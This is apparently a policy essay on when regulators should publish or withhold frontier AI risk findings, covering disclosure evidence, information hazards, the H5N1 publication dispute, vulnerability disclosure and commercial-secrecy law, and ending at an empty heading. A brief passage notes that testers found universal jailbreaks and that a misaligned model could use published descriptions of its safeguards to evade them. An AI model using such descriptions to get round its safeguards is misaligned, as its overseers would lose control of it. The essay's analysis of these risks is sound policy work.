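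Publicity about the secrecy itself is more demanding. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already set out conditions for it, in a passage that Sagar quotes. The government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding the details. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and review the details after the government has carried it out. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, distinguishes shallow secrets, where the public knows that officials are withholding something, from deep secrets, where people outside a small group don't suspect that there is anything to ask about. He thinks citizens can consent to shallow secrets by agreeing to the rules for keeping them, but doubts that they can rationally consent to actions of which they will never have the faintest understanding.

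California's exemption for incident reports meets the first part of this standard fairly well. Elected legislators passed it openly and recorded their reason, and anyone can campaign to repeal it. It does less well on later review, because the law sets no date for publishing the reports, and anonymised annual totals are a poor substitute. The British AI Security Institute's confidentiality agreements with developers are harder to defend by this standard, because Parliament has never voted on what they may cover.

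*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* defends secrecy more broadly. It argues that the right to government information and its limits have the same source, because citizens authorise a legislature to define both. This is a reasonable defence of an exemption written into a statute, but a much weaker one of an official who withholds a document that no statute mentions.

Sagar objects that Thompson's conditions leave too much to the executive. Explaining why something is secret can itself reveal information, so officials must decide how much explanation is safe, and they can use that discretion to explain very little. In his example, American officials turned down repeated requests over half a century for even the most general intelligence budget figures, citing the need to protect "sources and methods". The public knew that a secret existed and could challenge it, but the challenges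 achieved little.

### Secret decision criteria

A regulator's capability threshold is a hard case for Thompson's reply because it could count as the policy itself or as a detail of the policy, which officials may hide. In substance it is the policy. If people know that the regulator will intervene when a model could give an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen, they know how much danger their government will tolerate. Otherwise they know only that the regulator will act at some point. The particular pathogens, the test questions and perhaps the pass mark are much closer to details.

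Luban's version of the Kantian test helps to separate two motives for keeping a threshold secret. A regulator may fear that developers would aim for just below the threshold. They would frustrate the policy, but for no morally good reason, so this fear does not show that the threshold is unjust. If the regulator instead fears that citizens would find the threshold far too lax and demand a stricter one, publicity would frustrate the policy for a very good reason. Officials may have both fears at once. Publishing the threshold in terms of the harm it is meant to prevent, while withholding the test questions, would solve most of the first problem and leave citizens free to object.

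If the regulator keeps the threshold entirely secret, citizens can contest only its secrecy. They can't tell whether the regulator applied the same standard to two developers, or changed it after seeing a result. In evidence published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described this as a "layering of secrecy", in which both the decisions and their basis are opaque. Later review would help only if the regulator had recorded and dated the threshold before making the decision.

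Thompson's reply therefore covers secret test material but not a secret threshold, unless even a general description of the threshold would help an attacker. Showing the threshold to legislators or an inspector in private makes the secret shallower, in Pozen's terms, but the public still can't judge the level of risk. On any reading, the regulator can't justify concealing that a threshold exists.

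### What disclosure rules have done in other fields

Whether publication also changes behaviour is an empirical question. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) observes that the usual arguments for disclosure "make sense on paper" but depend on assumptions about how citizens behave. Researchers have tested such assumptions for factories, water companies and restaurants, but not yet for frontier AI.

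A 1986 law created the US Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release but does not limit the releases. The government first published the figures in 1989, and reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the next decade or so. James Hamilton found in 1995 that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of first publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

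The overall decline in reported releases is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are no comparable figures from before publication and other environmental rules were tightening at the same time. The companies also estimate their own releases. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors in 2006, they found that large reported cuts in lead and nitric acid did not match the measured concentrations.

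Few people living near a factory know how a given tonnage of a solvent would affect them, but journalists and investors could still rank the companies because all of them reported in the same unit. Frontier developers use different tests and describe their results in different terms, so readers can't rank them this way. A developer could also improve its published result without making its model safer, for example by choosing an easier test.

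Drinking water reports provide better evidence about ordinary readers. Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to report to customers each year on contaminants and any violations of legal standards, and larger suppliers have had to mail these reports. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) used data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 to compare the change in violations among suppliers required to mail reports with the change among smaller ones. Mailing reduced total violations by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

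These effects are large for a leaflet, and the comparison group makes them more convincing than the factory figures. But they come from a single state, and suppliers do much of their own monitoring. Most households cannot change their water supplier, so managers probably wanted to avoid complaints and embarrassment. That is encouraging for AI, where people exposed to a risk often have no choice about it either. The water reports, however, could tell customers that their water had broken a legal limit. The public could react to a similar statement about a model without understanding the test behind it, but only if the regulator had set and published a limit.

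The most famous and most disputed evidence comes from restaurant hygiene. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within weeks, the county ordered restaurants to display their inspection results on a grade card in the window, starting in January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, hygiene scores had no effect on a restaurant's revenue, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B.

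Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous. Jin and Leslie therefore compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

This estimate was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people cited it in 61% of the policy debates they identified. They then extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. The main cause appears to have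 been contamination at a single egg ranch.

Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards, and it also fell in counties that had changed nothing. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the other Southern Californian counties as if they had just introduced grading, and got much the same "effect". When they corrected how the model compared trends, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

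Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not statistically significant, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but it would not easily explain why Orange County's rate fell twice as fast, or why both counties' rates had been falling before 1998. The reanalysis doesn't prove that grading had no effect either, because Ho and colleagues say in a summary of their work that improved designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

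The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But without the hospital result, it is harder to rule out that inspectors scored generously. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego. The Los Angeles cards show that a simple grade at the point of purchase can affect sales, but not that anyone became safer. A favourable market reaction to an AI risk grade would leave the same doubt about safety.

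The dispute also shows how outsiders can find an error. Governments relied on the illness result for years. Ho and colleagues could not have challenged it from the published conclusion alone, but they obtained the same state hospital records, reproduced the original estimate, and had the disease-coding notes that Leslie shared with them. Ho evidently did not conclude that disclosure is useless, since he was later a senior adviser on the California report that recommended more transparency for frontier AI.

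Publication has had mixed results in other fields. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing-home report cards in which patients chose better homes, but the effect was "minimal". Another study concluded that report cards on heart surgery had reduced welfare because hospitals became more selective about patients. A developer that must publish its test results could similarly avoid the tests most likely to reveal a serious problem.

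### Readers who cannot check the evidence

O'Neill raised a more basic objection in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that openness ends secrecy, but that deception does more damage to trust, and that people may write less truthfully when they know everything they write will become public. Publishing a claim that readers cannot check does not make it more trustworthy.

This objection is particularly strong for frontier AI, where companies write many of the disclosures themselves. A developer could truthfully say that experts tested its model extensively and that its safeguards performed well, without saying which tests the model nearly failed. Readers would feel better informed and might ask fewer questions. California bans misleading statements, but a vague reassurance is hard to challenge, especially when the evidence is confidential. Such disclosures could leave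 the public worse off than if the regulator openly said it was withholding the results.

The format of a disclosure makes some difference to its effect. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. It also found that a plain alert, shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores, produced a further 9% reduction. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive another.

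A short warning still needs supporting evidence that outsiders can check. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho argues for publishing detailed inspection data so that intermediaries can check how well a grading system works and explain the results to consumers. Independent AI researchers could play the same role for model evaluations when the details are safe to release. The public would then rely on people who could disagree with the company and explain why, which answers O'Neill better than a longer summary would.

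### Which parts of Model M's finding are needed

Suppose the overall finding in the invented file on Model M is that the model poses a moderate risk of helping with biological weapons, after accounting for its safeguards. The regulator could publish that finding, the reasons for it, the developer's name, or some combination of these.

Outsiders need the reasons behind an assessment to find errors in it. They could check its logic without knowing whose model it was, but they would need the name to test the model themselves. Buyers and investors mainly need the finding and the name, and a rating such as "moderate" would have to mean the same thing for every developer. If the regulator published the finding without a name, buyers and investors might penalize every developer a little or ignore the finding.

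Checking a regulator for favouritism requires all three parts, along with the threshold and the action the regulator took. A journalist who learned only that Model M posed a moderate risk and remained on sale could not tell whether the regulator had been lenient. The journalist would also need to know whether the regulator had restricted a rival's model on similar evidence.

To consent to a risk, citizens need the regulator's finding and enough of the reasons to understand what could happen, roughly how likely it is, and why the regulator considers the risk acceptable. They don't need the laboratory record. They can decide whether their government should tolerate a risk of this size without knowing the developer's name, although they would need the name to object to this particular approval. A regulator with a good reason to protect the developer's identity can therefore still tell the public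 what risk it has accepted on their behalf.

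## When publishing a risk finding would itself cause harm

In the invented file on Model M, the detailed record of the biological test would let a virologist check whether the regulator had judged the model fairly, but someone planning an attack could also use the answers it contains. Before releasing such a document, an official needs to estimate how much it would help an attacker and compare that with what the public would gain.

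### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues many types of information hazard, but does not try to measure how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Its categories can therefore help an official recognise a hazard, but not decide whether to publish a finding.

The most obvious category is the data hazard, in which specific details create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Model M's test record could be a data hazard if the model's answers were accurate enough to follow. The experts' assessment might be the most dangerous part, because it identifies the good answers, which an untrained reader usually can't do.

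A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and gives the example of the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even the news that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed. He also describes an attention hazard, in which someone draws attention to a particularly potent option that is already public. Attackers have to search countless ways of doing harm for the promising ones, and defenders who publish a careful analysis of their greatest vulnerabilities do much of that search for them.

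Even a one-sentence risk finding can help an attacker. If a regulator announced that Model M was unusually good at one particular stage of making a biological weapon, an attacker would learn which model to use and what to ask it about. The attacker would learn much less if the regulator published only a rating for biology as a whole.

Revealing a weakness before anyone has fixed it creates what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, where information makes an adversary stronger. He mentions a burglar who knows where people keep their money and when they will be home. In AI, the weakness might be a prompt that gets past a model's safety rules, or a gap in a company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use a description of its safeguards to evade them. Developers train models on large amounts of public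 text, so a regulator's report could end up in a later model's training data.

Secrecy can attract attention too. An attacker who learns that a government is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A regulator that normally published test scores and then withheld one would send a similar signal. It should therefore choose a format it can use for both good and bad results.

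Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. A model that has trained on the questions and answers may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also train its model to refuse those particular questions, which would make it look safer than it is. Either way, the regulator could no longer use the test to compare new models with old ones and would have to write another. It could instead publish a few questions it no longer uses, provided they are not hazardous themselves.

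### A rule for comparing harm and benefit

An official can make the comparison explicit by estimating four quantities:

- p is the probability that someone uses the published item in a serious attempt to cause harm.
- s is the share of the item's help that the attacker could not get elsewhere. It is 0 if everything useful is already in textbooks and 1 if all of it is new.
- D is the damage that the attack would cause, expressed in money.
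- B is the benefit of publication to the public, also expressed in money.

The expected harm of publishing is p × s × D, and publication is worthwhile if the benefit, B, is larger. The break-even probability, at which harm and benefit are equal, is p = B ÷ (s × D).

Suppose the regulator could publish Model M's biological result in one of three versions: the full record, the score with a general description of the test, or only whether the model passed. All the numbers that follow are invented. An attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and the chance that an attacker uses the published version is 1 in 1,000, whichever version it is.

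| Version | Benefit (B) | Share not available elsewhere (s) | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | $2 million | 30% | $3 million | −$1 million | 1 in 1,500 |
| Score and general description | $1.5 million | 0.5% | $50,000 | $1.45 million | About 1 in 33 |
| Pass or fail | $400,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $390,000 | 1 in 25 |

Publishing the full record has an expected harm of $3 million (0.001 × 0.3 × $10 billion), which exceeds the benefit of $2 million. The regulator should withhold the record unless it believes the chance of misuse is below 1 in 1,500. It could publish either of the shorter versions. The score with the general description is the better choice, because the description makes the result much more useful to outside experts and gives an attacker very little.

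These break-even figures compare each version with publishing nothing. An official who has already decided to publish the score should instead compare the full record with the score alone. In this example, the full record would add $500,000 of benefit and $2.95 million of expected harm, so publishing the extra detail would be justified only if the chance of misuse were below 1 in 5,900.

The share is easy to underestimate. An attacker who lacks a single step needs only that step, so an item that provides a tenth of the help may do more than a tenth of the damage, which multiplying by the share would miss. Experts should therefore judge how much closer the item would bring a plausible attacker to success, even if only one of its pages is new.

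### When the damage is extreme

Changing one number in the example can reverse the decision. If the attack started a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, a thousand times as much, the expected harm would also rise a thousandfold, to $50 million for the score and $10 million for the pass-or-fail result, so the regulator should publish neither. The break-even probability for the score would fall from about 1 in 33 to about 1 in 33,000.

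The regulator would then need to know whether the probability was above or below 1 in 33,000, and nobody has a good way of finding out. Jackson and colleagues describe few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results, as the US Reactor Safety Study did in 1975. That works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that people use for almost anything. One newer framework for AI sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, but they may be too wide to settle a decision like this one. One official might reasonably choose 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a million, and the same rule would lead them to opposite decisions.

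The benefit may be just as uncertain. A warning that led governments to stockpile vaccines could help prevent the same pandemic, which could make it worth billions of dollars. An official who considers the pandemic when estimating the harm of publication, but not when estimating the benefit, will nearly always choose secrecy. Bostrom points out that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. He also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders owe their power chiefly to their access to secrets. The people who estimate the probability of harm may therefore have a reason to estimate it high.

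In the example, the full record causes 45 times as much expected harm per dollar of benefit as the score. This ratio does not depend on the disputed probability or amount of damage, as long as they are the same for both versions. The share is easier to investigate than the probability, because experts can search the published literature for what the record contains. If the regulator is still unsure, it can publish the score first and add details later.

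### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

American officials faced this kind of decision in 2011, over two papers on H5N1 bird flu that had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each led a team that altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals this way.

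The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers before publication. In 2005 the board had recommended open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. This time it unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, announced the advice on 20 December 2011. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including an article in which board members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

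The advice was not binding, and the journals agreed to consider it only if the health officials and researchers who needed the full results could still get them. On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to read the full and shortened papers under tight security. The group concluded that publishing shortened versions was not viable, because nobody could quickly set up a system for sending the missing details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. The group was hardly neutral, since it included people directly involved in the research, but it also included representatives of countries where the virus was circulating.

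The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It heard a classified security briefing and saw new, unpublished evidence about the virus in the field. One of the scientists explained that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The government still had no system for sharing the details securely. The NSABB (2012) then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions.

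The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that knowledge of the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to withhold useful information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's recommendation. Both papers appeared later that year.

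The scientists had revised the documents before the board reversed its position. Its members also judged misuse less likely, and the benefit larger, than they had in December. But 18 experts who had seen the same evidence still split two to one. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) acknowledges that such assessments ultimately depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

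That report lists four features that may justify restricting research: it produces a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and misuse would require little further information and only readily accessible expertise. These overlap with the damage, share and probability in the expected-harm rule, but the board did not multiply them. It thought one feature, such as exceptionally severe harm, could be decisive on its own. Its March findings had also allowed for risks too great for any benefit to justify. This approach avoids false precision, but it gives officials little help in deciding whether a particular risk is that great.

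Laboratories needed the hazardous details in the flu papers because they had to know the mutations to look for them. But most people who would benefit from Model M's result don't need the test questions in its record. A regulator would also probably have far fewer specialists to supply than the WHO, but it should still arrange a secure way to reach them before the first hazardous result arrives.

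### Repair periods for software flaws

Software companies routinely deal with information that would help attackers if published. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the software's maintainers privately, then publishes the flaw after a fixed period. The delay allows time to protect users before attackers can read about the flaw. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring it, which would leave users exposed to anyone who found it independently.

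Anthropic, which uses its own models to find flaws in other people's software, describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the exceptions it allows. A maintainer who is making progress can have another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target for a fix shrinks to 7 days, because secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from them. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 30 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator and will publish when the disclosure period ends.

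Each user who installs the patch reduces the harm that an attacker could be expected to do with the published details, and the 45-day wait gives users time to install it. This works only if someone writes the patch in time. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had told maintainers of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so the unpatched share is not a failure rate. But Anthropic's models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate findings, and maintainers may struggle to keep up. If the 90 days run out before a patch is ready, publication exposes users to attack.

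Waiting also delays what the public learns about the AI model that found the flaws. Anthropic notes that published flaws lag behind what its models can do. To provide some evidence in the meantime, it posts a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed.

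A regulator could post a hash of Model M's test record, or of a secret threshold, to show later that it had not rewritten the document after making its decision. It would need to add random text to a very short document, such as a pass-or-fail result, or readers could discover the result by hashing both possible answers. A hash can't show that the original document was accurate.

Some flaws in AI models fit the software convention well. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, which the companies used to strengthen the safeguards. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, one fix can protect everybody. A regulator could therefore give the developer a deadline for fixing the flaw, check the fix and then publish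 the flaw.

The convention of waiting 90 days before publishing does not fit a dangerous capability in a model whose weights the developer has released. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can't patch or recall those copies, so the wait alone would not make the finding any less useful to an attacker.

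In that situation, a regulator should tie the delay to something that would reduce the danger. NSABB suggested it may be right to hold back a flu finding until effective countermeasures are widely available. For a biological capability in an AI model, countermeasures might include a vaccine or better screening of orders for genetic material. These could take years, so the regulator should set dates to review its decision. Secrecy would also achieve less than it would for a model the developer still controls, because anyone with the weights can run their own tests. A prompt warning could help hospitals and health agencies prepare, so the regulator may have good reason to publish a score quickly and withhold the detailed record.

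### Scores without methods: the Mythos Preview evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the test scores of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, along with the number of attempts and the computing budget in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). It doesn't include the test tasks or transcripts of the model's attempts.

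In AISI's expert-level exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

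AISI also explained the limits of its results. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Readers can use these statements to recognise exaggerated news reports.

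Attackers can't learn a usable method from the scores, but they can learn which model would be worth obtaining, which is an attention hazard. The hazard was smaller because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public. In the same post, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. A similar score for a model that anyone could download would be more useful to attackers, but defenders would also need the warning more urgently.

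Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can judge how much the results might be due to chance. Three successes in 10 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. There was other evidence of progress, though, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

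*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also explains that the 32 steps of The Last Ones form nine milestones, and describes in general terms the attack's aim and the tools available to the model. A security expert can judge from this whether the exercise resembles a real intrusion, but an attacker would learn little because the general stages of an intrusion are already well known.

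Outsiders can't repeat the test from the published scores, or confirm that the tasks were as hard as AISI believed. Without the transcripts, they can't look for signs that the model had trained on a similar exercise or exploited a mistake in the simulation. They also have to trust that AISI reported its unfavourable results. AISI has no model to sell, which makes its account more credible than a developer's, but it still depends on developers for permission to test. Another institute could check the results by testing the same models on its own unpublished tasks and comparing the rankings.

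## Commercial secrecy and the fear that publicity silences developers

A developer that voluntarily lets AISI test a model may want promises of secrecy in return. Companies usually defend such promises by saying that publication would help their rivals and would make developers tell the regulator less in future. These claims need different evidence, because either can be true without the other. A training method may be valuable to a competitor even if the law requires its owner to keep reporting it. A developer may describe its next near miss more vaguely if its last account appeared in the newspapers, even if that account was worthless to competitors. An official who records both claims as "commercial confidentiality" can't tell which one the company has supported with evidence.

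### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it is valuable, well guarded and not readily discoverable by other people. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* lists actual secrecy as a separate requirement. A company that closely guards a technique may still have no trade secret if competitors can work it out by studying the product.

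xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a very broad claim of this kind in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that an appeal is part of the litigation still ahead. The ruling is preliminary and concerns only a high-level summary, so it gives little guidance on a detailed training recipe.

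Federal courts define trade secrets more narrowly when someone requests government records. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, a trade secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described the finished product. By the same reasoning, Model M's training method could be a trade secret, but its score on a biological test could not.

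### FOIA's exemption for confidential business information

The score might still be exempt from release. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and the much larger category of privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. Congress did not define "confidential", and the courts have changed their reading of it more than once.

In 1974 the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information or substantially harm the company's competitive position. AI companies make much the same claims today. The same court narrowed the rule in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. The case concerned safety reports that a nonprofit body of nuclear power companies had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court kept the 1974 tests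 for information that companies had to submit, but protected voluntary information whenever its owner would not customarily release it. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) accordingly told officials that the difference between required and voluntary submissions was pivotal.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop took in through the federal food-stamp programme. The trial judge found that the figures could help competitors, though not enough to cause *substantial* harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It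 did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The dissenting justices would have required proof of some harm.

Most of what a frontier developer gives a regulator in confidence would meet that definition. But under a condition Congress added in 2016, an agency that withholds information must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits release. The Supreme Court did not consider this because the newspaper had made its request before the condition took effect.

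Judges disagree about which harm counts. One in northern California decided that the loss of confidentiality was itself the harm, so any release would cause it. The Second Circuit rejected that reading in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) because it would give the new condition no effect, and required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked for records on Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had unanimously recommended against approving the drug, but a senior official overruled them. The agency released more than 45,000 pages but removed parts of the reports on the clinical studies.

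Seife lost. Sarepta, the manufacturer, had explained how rivals could use the missing passages to develop similar drugs, run comparative trials or predict its next research. Seife's own expert conceded that some of the information had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court counted this against him. Seife also argued that similar data were already public, but he had not identified what was public when he made his request. The judges were concerned about the dispute inside the FDA, but FOIA has no exception for releases that would benefit public health. After this ruling, a company may need to show only modest commercial harm, if it describes the harm specifically.

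The condition may not help people who want to check a company's public claims. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) describes a challenge over documents that Tyson Foods submitted to get a climate-friendly beef label approved. The court let the government withhold parts of the accounting method because the court foresaw competitive harm. A developer could likewise advertise a safety score while the government kept the method behind it confidential.

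Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generates itself. The Department of Justice cites a 1969 case in which the Veterans Administration tested private companies' hearing aids with its own staff and equipment. The court held that the resulting data did not come from the manufacturers. Test results that a government institute produces for an AI model closely resemble those data. But the exemption can cover a government document that summarises information a company supplied, or that would let a reader reconstruct it. Officials should therefore write up their own findings separately from the developer's explanations.

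The federal Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose trade secrets and much other confidential business information without legal authority, so they are not always free to release exempt material. They have more control before the material arrives, because several courts have held that a company cannot claim confidentiality if the agency told it beforehand that the information would be published. A regulator with the power to demand reports could announce at the outset which parts it will publish. An institute that relies on developers to share material voluntarily could do the same, but a developer might then refuse.

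### How Europe treats clinical trial data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received a similar request about another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, PTC Therapeutics' Translarna. It agreed to give another pharmaceutical company a clinical study report from PTC's application, after removing some passages. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and upheld the release. It held that a company has to show how disclosing particular passages would harm it, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended ruling for PTC.

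Both agencies released many pages and removed others, so the outcomes differ less than one would expect from who won. American judges also require specific harm. But the Second Circuit accepted a fairly general account of how rivals could benefit, while the European court gave little weight to what PTC had spent on producing the report or to the industry's custom of keeping such reports private.

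Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA also publishes the clinical reports that companies submit for new medicines. It does this without waiting for a request, once it has finished assessing them. Companies propose redactions and the agency decides which to accept, starting from the position that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. Reviewing the reports takes a lot of staff time. The agency suspended most of the programme in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and only began to resume it in 2023. An AI regulator with a small staff should expect the same difficulty if it promises to review every page.

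Drug companies lose less from publication than AI developers might. For eight years, European law generally prevents makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's trial data, and users of the EMA's website must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for their own products. An AI developer whose training method became public would have no such protection unless it held a patent. The European approach is therefore much better suited to reports on how a model performs than to reports on how to build one.

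It also weakens the argument that an entire AI model report should be confidential, although a developer could cite Article 78 of the AI Act, which PTC could not. A Commission official who refuses a request would be safer identifying the passages whose disclosure would cause harm.

### Why bank examinations are secret

The claim that publicity makes companies less frank is harder to test, because outsiders can't see what companies tell a regulator in private. In a 2022 case mentioned in the Department of Justice guide, a judge thought an agency's fear of reduced candour was reasonable but found its evidence too vague to justify withholding the records at that stage. Bank supervision provides a fuller test because governments have used both secrecy and publicity there for years.

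American bank examiners read internal documents, question managers and rate each bank from 1 to 5. Their reports, letters and ratings are confidential supervisory information, and a bank may not publish even its own rating without permission. FOIA has a separate exemption for examination records, so regulators can withhold them without proving competitive harm.

A bank manager who knows that depositors will never read the examiner's report can admit that some loans are worse than they appear in the accounts, and the examiner can record a suspicion without first proving it. Secrecy also protects banks from runs. If a poor rating became public, depositors might withdraw their money simply because they expected others to, and a bank that could have recovered would fail.

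An AI developer that loses customers after a bad finding can still fix the model, so the danger of a run is a poor reason to keep AI findings secret. The argument that publicity discourages candour applies better. It may even be stronger for AI than for banks, because a developer could decline AISI's next test, while a bank that resents publicity still has to give supervisors its records.

### Publishing stress-test results

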